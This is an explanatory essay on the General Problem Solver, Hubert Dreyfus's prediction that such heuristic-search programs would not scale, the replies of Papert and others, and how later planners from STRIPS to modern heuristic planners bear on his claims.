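# Dreyfus's prediction that Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver would not scale

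## What was the General Problem Solver, and what did its authors promise?

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a computer program, in 1957. Newell and Shaw worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They meant the program to solve many kinds of problems by one method, and also offered it as a theory of how people think. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, GPS "set the paradigm" for artificial intelligence research for almost a decade, though researchers later gave it up. Its best-known critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND, that GPS and programs like it had succeeded only on simple problems and would stall on complex ones. He returned to the argument in his 1972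 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

### Problems as search

Newell, Shaw and Simon described GPS in a paper for a Paris conference in June 1959, which the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) published the next month. In their scheme, a problem has a starting state, a goal, and a set of operators, which are permitted steps that turn one state into another. In chess, the states are positions on the board, the operators are the legal moves, and the goal is any position with the opponent's king in checkmate. In mathematical proof, the starting state is a set of axioms, the goal is a theorem, and the operators are the rules of inference. A solution is a sequence of operators that leads from the start to the goal.

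One way to find such a sequence is to try them all, but there can be too many. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30. Counting both players' moves, looking one move ahead therefore means examining 30 positions, two moves 900, three moves 27,000 and four moves 810,000. Ten moves ahead there are about 590 trillion, and a machine that examined a million positions a second would need almost nineteen years to get through them. For a whole game of 40 moves by each player, Shannon estimated 10<sup>120</sup> variations.

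This multiplication of paths at each step is called exponential growth. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine thirty times as fast can search only one move further in the same time. Newell, Shaw and Simon relied instead on heuristics, which are rules or estimates that guide search towards promising steps. If a heuristic picks out three moves worth considering in each position, searching ten moves ahead produces 59,049 positions, which is manageable. However, the heuristic may discard the one move that wins, and they were clear that their heuristics guaranteed nothing. The growth also remains exponential, though with a smaller base. In *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, Newell and Simon (1964) wrote that the rules in the chess programs of the day did not eliminate the growth of the tree and "only serve to control it".

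### From the Logic Theorist to GPS

The same three men had already written one program that worked by heuristic search. The Logic Theorist, which first ran in the summer of 1956, looked for proofs in the elementary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". They tested it on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived mathematics from logical axioms. They gave the program the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, in order, and let it use each theorem it had proved in later proofs. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reports that it proved 38 of the 52. About half of the proofs took less than a minute and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step in the proof.

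The order of the problems mattered a good deal. In the first run, the program found a one-step proof of Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With the earlier theorems erased from its memory, it found no proof. When the experimenters restored a single earlier theorem as a hint, it found a three-step proof after fifteen minutes.

Newell and his colleagues compared this with the main exhaustive method they had devised, which they estimated would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of heuristics, because better exhaustive methods existed. Dreyfus pointed out that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics.

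The Logic Theorist could only do logic, and its heuristics came largely from its designers' reflections on their own thinking. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) recalled that the two of them found a more general method in the summer of 1957 by studying the record of one person solving logic problems. They called it means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference between them, applies an operator known to reduce differences of that kind, and then compares again. The authors illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car will not start. It needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can reach the shop by telephone.

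GPS turned this chain of reasoning into three types of goal, each with its own method:

- **Transform** one object into another. GPS compares the two. If they differ, it sets up a goal of reducing the difference, and then a new goal of transforming the result into the desired object.
- **Reduce** a difference. GPS looks in a table that lists, for each kind of difference, the operators that affect it, and sets up a goal of applying one of them.
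- **Apply** an operator. If the object has the right form for the operator, GPS produces the new object. If not, it sets up a goal of transforming the object into that form.

The third method thus leads back to the first. The program is recursive. Pursuing one goal creates others of the same types, and these create more, until GPS reaches steps it can take immediately. To keep its search focused, GPS works on the most difficult differences first, even if this introduces easier ones. It also evaluates each goal before pursuing it and can reject it.

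None of this is specific to logic or any other subject. The authors called the program "general" because they had separated the methods of problem solving from the description of the problem, so the same methods could work with a different description.

### A worked example

One problem in their 1959 paper was to turn R·(~P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R. The dot means "and", ∨ means "or", ~ means "not" and ⊃ means "if … then", so the first expression reads "R, and if not P then Q", and the second reads "Q or P, and R". GPS had twelve rules for rewriting such expressions, and the solution uses two of them.

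| Expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that GPS applies |
|---|---|---|
| R·(~P⊃Q) | Position: R is on the left and should be on the right | Rule 1: A·B becomes B·A |
| (~P⊃Q)·R | Connective: the left part has ⊃ and should have ∨ | Rule 6: A⊃B becomes ~A∨B |
| (P∨Q)·R | Position: P and Q are in the wrong order | Rule 1: A∨B becomes B∨A |
| (Q∨P)·R | None | |

GPS starts with the goal of transforming the first expression into the last. It compares the two and finds a difference in position. Position ranks as the least serious kind of difference, but this one affects the whole expression, and differences in the whole take precedence over differences inside a part. The table lists rule 1 as relevant to position. The expression fits the rule, with A standing for R and B for the bracket, so GPS swaps the two sides.

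The next comparison finds the wrong connective in the left part. The first rule GPS finds for changing connectives is rule 5, which turns A∨B into ~(~A·~B). But ~P⊃Q contains no ∨, so GPS would have to change the connective before it could apply rule 5, and changing the connective was already the goal. It rejects this subgoal as no easier than the one it came from and goes on to rule 6. With ~P in place of A, rule 6 gives ~~P∨Q, which simplifies to P∨Q. Another use of rule 1 puts the letters in the right order, the final comparison finds no difference, and the problem is solved. The whole search took sixteen goals for three rewritings, and the authors warned that their printed examples kept close to the correct path and gave too little idea of the trial and error involved.

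They moved GPS from logic to trigonometry by supplying new objects and operators while keeping the same methods. GPS could then prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1. The proof took 33 goals. GPS also solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which the two groups must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so GPS had a second method, planning, to compensate. In logic, GPS would ignore the connectives and the order of the letters, solve the resulting simpler problem, and use the solution as an outline for the real one. A plan shortens the search by splitting a long problem into several short ones. With ten choices at each step, a nine-step problem has a billion paths, while three three-step problems have 3,000 in total. A plan could turn out to be worthless, as the first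 one did in the authors' example, where the second led to a proof.

### What the programmer had to supply

Before GPS could work on a subject, a person had to describe that subject to it. For logic, this meant defining what counts as an expression and stating the twelve rules, each with the form it accepts and the form it produces. It also meant naming six kinds of difference between expressions, writing procedures to detect them, linking them to the rules in the table, and ranking them by difficulty. The person could then pose a problem by supplying a given expression and a desired one.

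Newell, Shaw and Simon expected the machine to take over some of this work. They thought it would not be hard to write a program that filled in the table by comparing the two sides of each rule. If A and B change places, for example, the rule affects position. Simon's memoir mentions later schemes in which GPS produced its own operators from a small set of primitive ones and learned which differences each operator reduced. Newell, Shaw and Simon also acknowledged in 1959 that GPS worked with only the most general features of a subject. They wrote that it would need to learn the tricks a trigonometry student picks up, such as reducing everything to sines and cosines.

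### A theory of human thought

The authors thought of GPS as a theory as well as a tool. They built it to describe, as closely as they could, how college students behaved when solving logic problems in the laboratory. The students talked as they worked, and the experimenters recorded what they said in a protocol. GPS could print a trace of the goals it set up and the rules it tried on the same problem. The program agrees with a student if, for example, the student proposes to swap the two sides of an expression at the point where the trace has a goal of reducing a difference in position. The theory fails to account for anything the student tries that never appears in the trace.

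Psychologists had long since discredited introspection, in which subjects theorise about their own minds. Newell and colleagues distinguished it from their own method, in which subjects thought aloud. They argued that thinking aloud is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test paper is. They also denied that they were likening the brain to a computer. They regarded a program as a theory of a person's behaviour, in the way that a differential equation is a theory of an electrical circuit, and used the computer to work out what the theory predicted. Simon held this view for decades. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein subtitled a paper about the mind as computer "Birth of a Metaphor", he wrote to them that he did not regard it as a metaphor at all.

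Newell and Simon were sometimes modest about their evidence. Dreyfus quotes their conclusion from 1961, after they had compared a GPS trace with a protocol that partly matched it. They wrote that the "fragmentary evidence" encouraged them to think GPS "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking.

### The predictions of 1957

Newell and Simon made bolder claims about the future. On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell had prepared the speech together, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reproduces it at length. Operations research applies mathematics to running organisations, and Simon began with what the field could not yet do. It could handle well-structured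 problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, but most executive decisions are not like that. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has to find the right words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of an educational system.

Simon told his audience that heuristic programs were about to open up this territory. He admitted that successful examples were "still very few". All the same, he made four predictions for the next ten years:

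1. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

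After the predictions, Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that in a "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal. According to Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), he thought the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and they answered each of the three charges.

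In the 1959 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon expressed "some hope" that GPS might manage everyday common-sense thinking, since the father's reasoning about the nursery school had the same form as the program's proofs. In 1958, writing about computers that would prove important theorems and compose music, they had judged that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power still lacking. Dreyfus attacked this extrapolation from the problems that programs had solved to the much harder ones ahead.

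## What did Dreyfus predict, and on what grounds?

Dreyfus first gave his objections in an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, and RAND issued them as a paper in December 1965. With about two years left in Simon's ten-year forecast, Dreyfus began by comparing what programs could do with what their creators had expected. He found a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in game playing, problem solving and language translation. Pattern recognition, the fourth area he reviewed, had started late and without easy early successes, and he thought it had soon stalled too.

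Machine translation was Dreyfus's clearest case of early success followed by disappointment. By 1954 a computer could look up words one at a time in a stored dictionary, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on research. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a respected worker in the field, concluded that researchers had solved many problems but "just the simplest ones". Geometry followed the same pattern. Herbert Gelernter's program proved school theorems in 1959, and the next year he wrote that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no such theorems appeared in that time.

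Dreyfus's evidence about GPS came mainly from Newell himself. In December 1962 Newell published a RAND report on the difficulties of organising programs such as GPS, admitting that most of them were "unsolved to some extent". Dreyfus added that nobody had since reported progress on them. This is thin evidence of a dead end, since researchers in a healthy field also publish lists of unsolved problems. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long and angry memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Seymour Papert (1968) complained that Dreyfus declared the difficulties Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs to be obstacles for all possible programs.

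Dreyfus knew that a slowdown could have more than one explanation. Further progress might take increasing effort, as acceleration takes increasing energy near the speed of light. Or researchers might need a different method altogether, like a man trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree. To argue for the second explanation, he had to find something that people do when they solve problems and that programs like GPS do not.

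### Where GPS and the student parted

Dreyfus examined Newell and Simon's own data. They had compared a GPS trace with a student's protocol on the same logic problem and listed five places where the two differed. Dreyfus discussed two of them.

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, reprinted a trace in which GPS had to turn (R⊃~P)·(~R⊃Q) into ~(~Q·P), which meant getting rid of R. One difference between GPS and a student whose protocol Dreyfus quotes concerned rule 8, which lets the solver keep either half of an "and" expression and drop the other. GPS tried the two halves in separate cycles. It kept the left half, found that Q was missing and gave up, then went back, kept the right half, found that P was missing and gave up again. The student mentioned both options together and dismissed the rule in one remark, because it meant "eliminating either the Q or the P".

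Newell and Simon suggested that the student might have gone through both cycles silently and reported the results together. Dreyfus thought that the student saw the two halves as playing the same role, and so dealt with them at the same time. He became less sure of this, changing "probably" in 1965 to "possibly" in 1972.

The other mismatch was more serious. GPS used rule 6, which exchanges ⊃ for ∨, on both halves of the expression and got (~R∨~P)·(R∨Q). It then needed to change the sign of R in the right half, so it used rule 6 again, which turned that half back into ~R⊃Q. The student, at this point, said that he should have used rule 6 only on the left half, and went back to correct himself. Newell and Simon conceded that "nothing exists in the program that corresponds to this", and proposed giving GPS some hindsight about its actions. Dreyfus compared the proposal to the epicycles that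 ancient astronomers used to rescue their theory of the planets. He argued that GPS would bog down if it rechecked every past step at each stage, and that it would need a very selective way of choosing steps if it rechecked only some.

The trace supports this less than he thought. When GPS applied rule 6 to the right half for the second time, it produced an expression identical to the one it had reached two expressions earlier, with rule 6 applied only on the left. This was the expression the student wanted. Comparing each new expression with the previous few would have revealed the repetition with very little computation. The mismatches count against GPS as a theory of how the student thought, and Dreyfus was entitled to ask what physicists would have thought of a law of falling bodies with five exceptions. But the mismatches do not show that the student was doing something no program could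 do.

### Who sorts the operators?

His better argument concerned planning, the method by which GPS solved a simplified problem and used the solution as an outline for the real one. To set this up, Newell, Shaw and Simon divided the twelve rules of their logic into two groups, which they described in a 1958 paper. Eight "essential" operators make large changes to an expression, such as turning P∨P into P, and four "inessential" ones make small changes, such as turning P∨Q into Q∨P. The simplified problem leaves out whatever the inessential operators affect.

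Dreyfus pointed out that the description of the program begins only after Newell, Shaw and Simon had decided what mattered in the problem, a step the psychologist Max Wertheimer called finding its "deeper structure". The program was left to search what remained. Three psychologists who admired the work, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, later wrote that "the machine can decide to ignore" the connectives and the order of the symbols. Dreyfus replied in his book that the programmers, not the machine, had made that decision.

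That is correct as a description of GPS. Dreyfus also argued that having a machine sort GPS's operators would not help. A second program written to do the sorting would also have to tell what matters from what does not, so it would need a third program to structure its own task, and so on. Unless a person made the distinction at some stage, the result would be "an infinite regress of planning programs".

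The regress follows only if every program that sorts operators needs another program to sort for it, and GPS's logic problems do not require that. A planning program has to ignore some of GPS's six kinds of difference between expressions, and there are only 64 ways to choose which. A fixed procedure could try all 64 on a set of practice problems and keep whichever solved the most in the least time. With so few choices, it would need no insight into logic, so the regress would stop there.

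Somebody would still have had to supply the six kinds of difference, unless a machine could learn those too. Marvin Minsky of MIT had suggested that a program would develop its sense of relevance from experience, and Dreyfus answered that nobody can learn from experience without already having a sense of relevance. His answer seems too strong, because learning by trial and error requires some way to vary what one does and some measure of success, but it doesn't have to start with a grasp of what is essential. Dreyfus himself had described an example in 1965, a pattern-recognition program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and evaluated its own features. It recognised only five letters, but he conceded that it showed the problem of finding features was "partially soluble".

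Children would face the same regress if the argument held for all learners. Dreyfus accepted in the book that children begin with certain fixed responses, without which "learning could never get started". He left open whether a computer could start the same way and work up to intelligence, but he doubted it because he thought human learning depends on needs that are indefinite until something satisfies them.

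The argument is stronger for problems that nobody has stated formally. Dreyfus gave the example of betting on a horse race. Age, jockey and past performance usually suffice, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have quarrelled with the owner. There is no list of six differences here, and no one can write out in advance everything that might matter. Dreyfus himself distinguished formal problems, where planning is "a matter of practical necessity", from ill-defined ones, where it is necessary in principle. So for the logic problems that GPS worked on, he had a sound complaint about what the programmers had done, but he had not proved that machines could do no better.

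### Counting out and zeroing in

Dreyfus made a parallel argument about chess. He quoted a player who began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and then worked through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, too few to have found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders. In 1972 Dreyfus contrasted this with MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which once examined 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes.

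Simon could answer that the player had searched for the rook unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why the player would then ever stop counting unconsciously. If unconscious counting is fast and accurate, he argued, it should continue until it finds the best move, and if it isn't, repeating it slowly and consciously gains nothing. But a quick, rough process could propose moves for a slow, careful one to check. Dreyfus conceded in the book that his point was not a proof and only shifted the burden of proof to the other side.

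He also thought that any good rule for judging positions would be circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on factors such as who has the initiative, and these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program would therefore have to use crude definitions or get stuck in a loop. He overlooked a standard solution, which is to start with rough values for everything and correct them in turn.

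### Four kinds of intelligent activity

To say where programs would succeed and where they would fail, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas.

| Area | Examples in the 1965 paper | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Learning nonsense syllables, trial and error in a maze, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal | Nim, tic-tac-toe, checkers, proof in decidable mathematics | Programmable |
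| Complex formal | Chess, go, complex combinatory problems, proof in undecidable mathematics | Programmable "to only a small extent" |
| Non-formal | Riddles, open-ended problems, translation that depends on context | "Totally intractable" |

A class of mathematical questions is decidable if a mechanical procedure can settle every question in it, and undecidable otherwise. Dreyfus's table lists means-ends analysis under simple formal problems and planning under complex formal ones. GPS therefore sat at the boundary between the two, which Dreyfus thought programs would struggle to cross.

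Dreyfus acknowledged that simple and complex formal systems differed in degree, but said that exponential growth turned this into a difference in kind. In 1965 he counted checkers as simple, because a program could "explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert showed that this was impossible. By his figure of about seven legal moves in a typical position, there are some 80 quadrillion sequences of twenty moves, and a machine that examined a million a second would need about 2,500 years. In the 1972 book Dreyfus changed "all possibilities" to "all plausible moves", dropped checkers from the simple games in the table, and cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program as evidence that heuristics can work to some extent in complex formal systems.

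### The four claims

Readers often treat Dreyfus's forecast as a single prediction that AI would fail. The 1965 paper contains at least four claims, and they can come out differently:

- The stagnation claim is that programs of the GPS kind would not carry their success on simple problems over to complex ones. On page 24 Dreyfus wrote that the part of thought requiring insight had "proved intractable to step-wise programs such as the GPS".
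- The search claim is that heuristic search would not match skilled people in chess, go and other complex formal tasks. On page 67 he wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot".
- The structuring claim is that a machine cannot itself tell the essential features of a problem from the inessential. On page 29 he wrote that this ability "seems to be a uniquely human form of information processing".
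- The digital-computer claim is that significant progress on complex formal and non-formal tasks would need a different machine. On page iii he wrote that it "must await computers of an entirely different sort".

The sentence about games is weaker than the claim it supports. A machine could beat every grandmaster and still lose an occasional game that a person would have won. As Papert observed, people also sometimes fail where someone else would succeed. The table, in which Dreyfus expected only small successes in chess and go, supports the search claim better.

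Evidence for one claim may not support another. If researchers abandoned GPS but another search program mastered chess, the stagnation claim would be right and the search claim wrong. A digital computer that learned for itself which features of a problem matter would refute the structuring claim and remove the main reason for believing that digital computers had to be abandoned.

### How firmly he meant it

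Dreyfus gave no dates. He wrote that the slowdown and the failed predictions "suggest the boundary may be near", but also that "only experimentation can determine" how far faster machines, better programming languages and clever heuristics could push it back. In the book, he called the reach of heuristics in complex formal tasks "an empirical question". He also listed what might help research progress again. For instance, a chess program needed something corresponding to "the master's way of seeing the board", with its promising and threatening areas, and problem-solving programs might benefit from long-range objectives.

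Dreyfus was inconsistent about finite games. On page 68 of the 1965 paper, he wrote that he had "only a practical objection" in the case of games like chess, since a machine could in principle work through every possibility. Five pages later, after the argument about circular definitions, he wrote that the limits of a heuristic chess program would become "a matter of principle".

Dreyfus also accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. He thought this did not help researchers, because nobody knew the equations that govern the brain, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long.

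### Was there stagnation?

The paper was poorly received in computing. The following year, RAND held a meeting of computer scientists to discuss it, among other topics. According to Dreyfus, participants called the paper "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". Papert, who attended, developed his objections in the 1968 memo.

Papert flatly denied that AI had stagnated. He wrote that Dreyfus had no measure of progress and had taken nearly all his examples from early work, much of it in an anthology published in 1963, so naturally he saw early success and then nothing. Papert also thought that Dreyfus mistook maturity for decline. He compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on metals or equations and could not have built an aeroplane alone. As AI researchers likewise turned to technical problems, an outsider who looked only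 for finished intelligent machines would see less and less.

Papert's strongest objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert believed that intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge and from operations on it, so he expected an intelligent program to be big. He therefore concluded very little from the failure of small experiments, some of which had less programming behind them than an ordinary computer language. He distinguished limits that no machine can pass from limits of theory, money and skilled people, and thought that money and people mattered most.

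This is a good reply to the digital-computer claim but a weaker one to the stagnation claim as it applied to GPS, because Papert's examples of progress came chiefly from chess and robotics. By 1972 Dreyfus also had better evidence. A report distributed by the National Academy of Sciences had found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and Newell and a colleague had announced in 1967 that they were ending their work on GPS. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading AI researcher, had written in 1968 that the field "still has little grasp" of how problem-solving programs could learn. Dreyfus had no standing in the field when he contradicted the people who built the programs, but some of them were now saying much the same about stagnation.

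### Today's programs, or digital computers as such?

After Dreyfus lost a chess game to MacHack, his critics quoted a line from his 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that the line correctly described the state of the art in 1965 and was not a prediction. He was right about the sentence, which is in the present tense and follows a summary of existing programs. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would defend his other claims in the same way and say, if a digital computer behaved intelligently tomorrow, that his denial had been true when he made it.

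Some of Dreyfus's claims were about digital computers as a type of machine. According to the summary of the 1965 paper, progress on both complex formal and non-formal tasks must wait for a successor to digital machines, and in the conclusion Dreyfus looked forward to "non-digital automata". In a later paper that Papert quotes, he wrote that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer". The book is a little more guarded. Near the end, Dreyfus called the human way of being in a situation unprogrammable in principle "using presently conceivable techniques". That leaves room for new techniques, but he still expected machines that could deal with everyday, non-formal life to be "nondigital automata". For chess and other complex formal tasks, the text supports a weaker reading, since he repeatedly left the question of how far heuristics could go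 to experiment.

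## Why was GPS given up, and did later planning programs get past toy problems?

Newell and George Ernst, a colleague at Carnegie, gave their final account of GPS in a 1967 report, which came out as a book two years later. Dreyfus quotes the preface, where they wrote that "this particular aggregate of IPL-V code should be laid to rest" (IPL-V was the language GPS was written in). But they denied that the report marked "a terminus to our research on general problem solvers".

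By then Ernst and Newell had extended GPS beyond its 1959 range to eleven kinds of task, including integration, the Tower of Hanoi, parsing sentences, measuring water with jugs, and working out how a monkey could reach some bananas. These were small problems. For example, the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, with three of each and a boat that holds two, takes only eleven crossings.

GPS was limited partly by memory. The program filled much of the computer's memory, and the data it generated soon filled the rest, so it could only solve "modest problems whose representation is not too elaborate". Ernst and Newell thought that bigger memories would help but that "conceptual difficulties would remain". In the same year, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) discussed how to describe problems to such a program.

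Dreyfus read the report as a public admission that GPS was "a dead end", and thought the program had collapsed under the weight of its own organisation. He seems to have been right about GPS itself. Papert's complaint about "puny machines" is not an adequate defence of the program, since its own developers said that a larger machine would not be enough. They were giving up the program but meant to continue the research. According to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell increasingly worked on finding and overcoming the limitations of his early programs, in pursuit of a general theory of the mind.

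### When means-ends analysis works

GPS removes differences one at a time. This works if it can remove them in some order without bringing back any it has already removed. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Once the largest disk is on the target peg, it never has to move again, and the same is then true of the next largest.

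In the 1969 paper *Sufficient Conditions for the Success of GPS*, Ernst worked out conditions that guarantee GPS will succeed. The computer scientist Richard Korf later studied problems that GPS cannot handle. In *Macro-Operators* (1985), he called a set of subgoals "serializable" if the solver can achieve them in some order without having to undo one to achieve the rest.

Korf's main example of a problem without such subgoals was Rubik's Cube. The obvious subgoals are to put each small piece in its place, but every known method of solving the cube disturbs pieces already in place. The ordinary cube also has too many positions to try them all, about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Korf calculated that a computer making a million twists a second would need 700,000 years on average.

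Korf also looked for a heuristic that might help. He computed how far each of the smaller 2×2×2 cube's 3,674,160 positions was from the solution, and the average was 8.76 moves. He tried four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the right place. Positions with a given score were nearly always about as far from the solution as the average position, and those that looked almost solved were further away.

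An extension of GPS that used macro-operators did work. A macro-operator is a fixed sequence of moves that the program applies as a single step. It may disturb the pieces already in place, but by the end it has restored them and put one more in position. *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (Korf 1982) described a program that found all 238 macro-operators it needed in about fifteen minutes. It could then solve any scrambled cube without further search, in about 90 moves on average, fewer than a sample of ten graduate students needed.

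Korf's analysis partly supports Dreyfus, who had said that GPS faced an obstacle that more speed would not remove. The small cube is an example, because a computer can examine every position and means-ends analysis still doesn't help. But Dreyfus attributed the obstacle to a lack of human insight, while Korf attributed it to interference between subgoals, which a program could get around by searching for macros.

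Korf's discussion of stacking blocks is more favourable to Dreyfus. Suppose a solver has to put block A on B and B on C. If it starts with A, it must take A off again before it can move B. Korf pointed out that GPS could solve all such problems if someone added the subgoal of putting the bottom block on the table and GPS then worked upwards. The problem becomes easy once a person has described it well, and Dreyfus made the same complaint about GPS's logic problems.

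However, programs also began to do some of this work. Korf's program chose its own order for solving the pieces of the cube, starting with a piece that the fewest moves affect and then repeatedly picking the piece that left the most moves free. Korf also mentions a program by Michael Goldstein that automatically built GPS's table of differences for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Guvenir and Ernst (1990) developed a method for learning the heuristic information that a person had had to give GPS. These are all formal puzzles with a few kinds of move, but Dreyfus's regress argument was supposed to apply to such puzzles too.

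### STRIPS and its successors

Means-ends analysis remained in use in planning after GPS was given up. A classical planning program receives a formal description of a starting state, a goal and the available actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. *Readings in Planning* (Allen, Hendler and Tate, 1990), an anthology of the field, opens its chapter on the field's beginnings with a paper on GPS.

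STRIPS, the most influential early planner, came from the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers were building Shakey, a robot cart that pushed boxes from room to room. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described the program's search as "GPS-like". Fikes had come from Carnegie, and in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled that they had taken GPS as their model.

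In STRIPS, each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and two lists of effects. The add list contains the facts that the action makes true, and the delete list contains those it makes false. For instance, pushing a box from b to c requires the robot and the box to be at b. The action deletes both facts and adds that the robot and the box are at c. Facts on neither list stay the same, so the programmer doesn't have to say that pushing one box leaves the other boxes alone.

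GPS needed a person to supply a table linking differences to operators, but STRIPS did not. It tried to prove that the goal already held, and when the proof failed, it looked for actions whose add lists, the facts an action makes true, contained the missing facts. If the goal was to have a box at c and no box was there, STRIPS would consider pushing, because pushing a box can make it true that a box is at c.

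The problems remained tiny, though. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, reported three tasks in a world with four rooms, a corridor, three boxes and a light switch. The program needed 66 seconds to find four steps for pushing the boxes together, 123 seconds to find five steps for reaching another room, and 113 seconds to find six steps for turning on the light. Two of those six steps were useless. The robot was to climb onto a box and straight off again before pushing it to the switch. (The real Shakey could not climb boxes at all.)

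Fikes and Nilsson warned in the same paper against giving STRIPS problems too far beyond its known abilities, because "the combinatorics of search" would make a solution unlikely. In 1993 they called the program "extremely limited" in the complexity of the problems it could solve. The stagnation claim still looked sound in 1971, because STRIPS had adopted GPS's method and improved on its descriptions but was finding plans of only half a dozen steps.

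STRIPS also gave researchers a way to automate the choice that had bothered Dreyfus, which was what to ignore when making an outline plan. Earl Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS (1974) divided the preconditions of actions into important ones and details. It first made a plan that satisfied the important ones, then filled in the details. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* credits it as the first system to automate the construction of such hierarchies, but finds that the method assumes the details are independent of each other and can make the planner perform worse when they aren't. Craig Knoblock's ALPINE later automated the whole construction. Neither program needed another program to determine what mattered, so the infinite regress that Dreyfus feared did not arise.

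### Heuristics from the problem description

Most classical planners now compute their own heuristics from the description of the problem, an idea that Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner developed in their planner HSP around 2000. Jörg Hoffmann's FF and Malte Helmert's Fast Downward took the approach further. HSP and FF base their heuristics on a simplified problem that ignores delete lists, the facts that each action makes false.

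Suppose a van is at a depot, a parcel is at a shop, and the goal is to have the parcel at the depot. The real solution takes four actions: drive to the shop, load the parcel, drive back and unload. In a simplified version of the problem, actions never make earlier facts false, so after driving to the shop the van is still at the depot too. It can then load the parcel and unload it at the depot without driving back, which makes three actions. The planner uses this number as an estimate of the distance to the goal.

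| State | Actions really needed | Estimate without deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Start: van at depot, parcel at shop | 4 | 3 |
| Van at garage, parcel at shop | 4 | 4 |
| Van at shop, parcel at shop | 3 | 3 |
| Van at shop, parcel in van | 2 | 2 |

The van can first go to either the garage or the shop. The estimate is 4 for the garage and 3 for the shop, so the search tries the shop first. Loading the parcel then lowers the estimate to 2.

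The simplified problem is much easier because no action can undo what an earlier one achieved. It therefore always meets the condition that GPS needed. Finding its shortest solution can still be hard, so HSP and FF use quick approximations.

This is fairly direct evidence against the structuring claim. Nobody has to specify that the shop matters and the garage doesn't, because the planner computes this with a fixed rule that applies equally well to parcels, blocks and elevators. People did invent the rule, as a defender of Dreyfus could point out, but they invented it once for all problems of this form. Newell, Shaw and Simon sorted the operators of logic by hand and would have had to do the same for the next subject.

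An experiment in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives some idea of how much the rule helps. Planners had 30 minutes for each of 720 problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. A simple planner written in Python solved 120 without any heuristic and 243 with FF's heuristic. Planners had clearly moved beyond Shakey's three boxes, since the largest block-stacking problem had 488 blocks and some plans ran to hundreds of steps.

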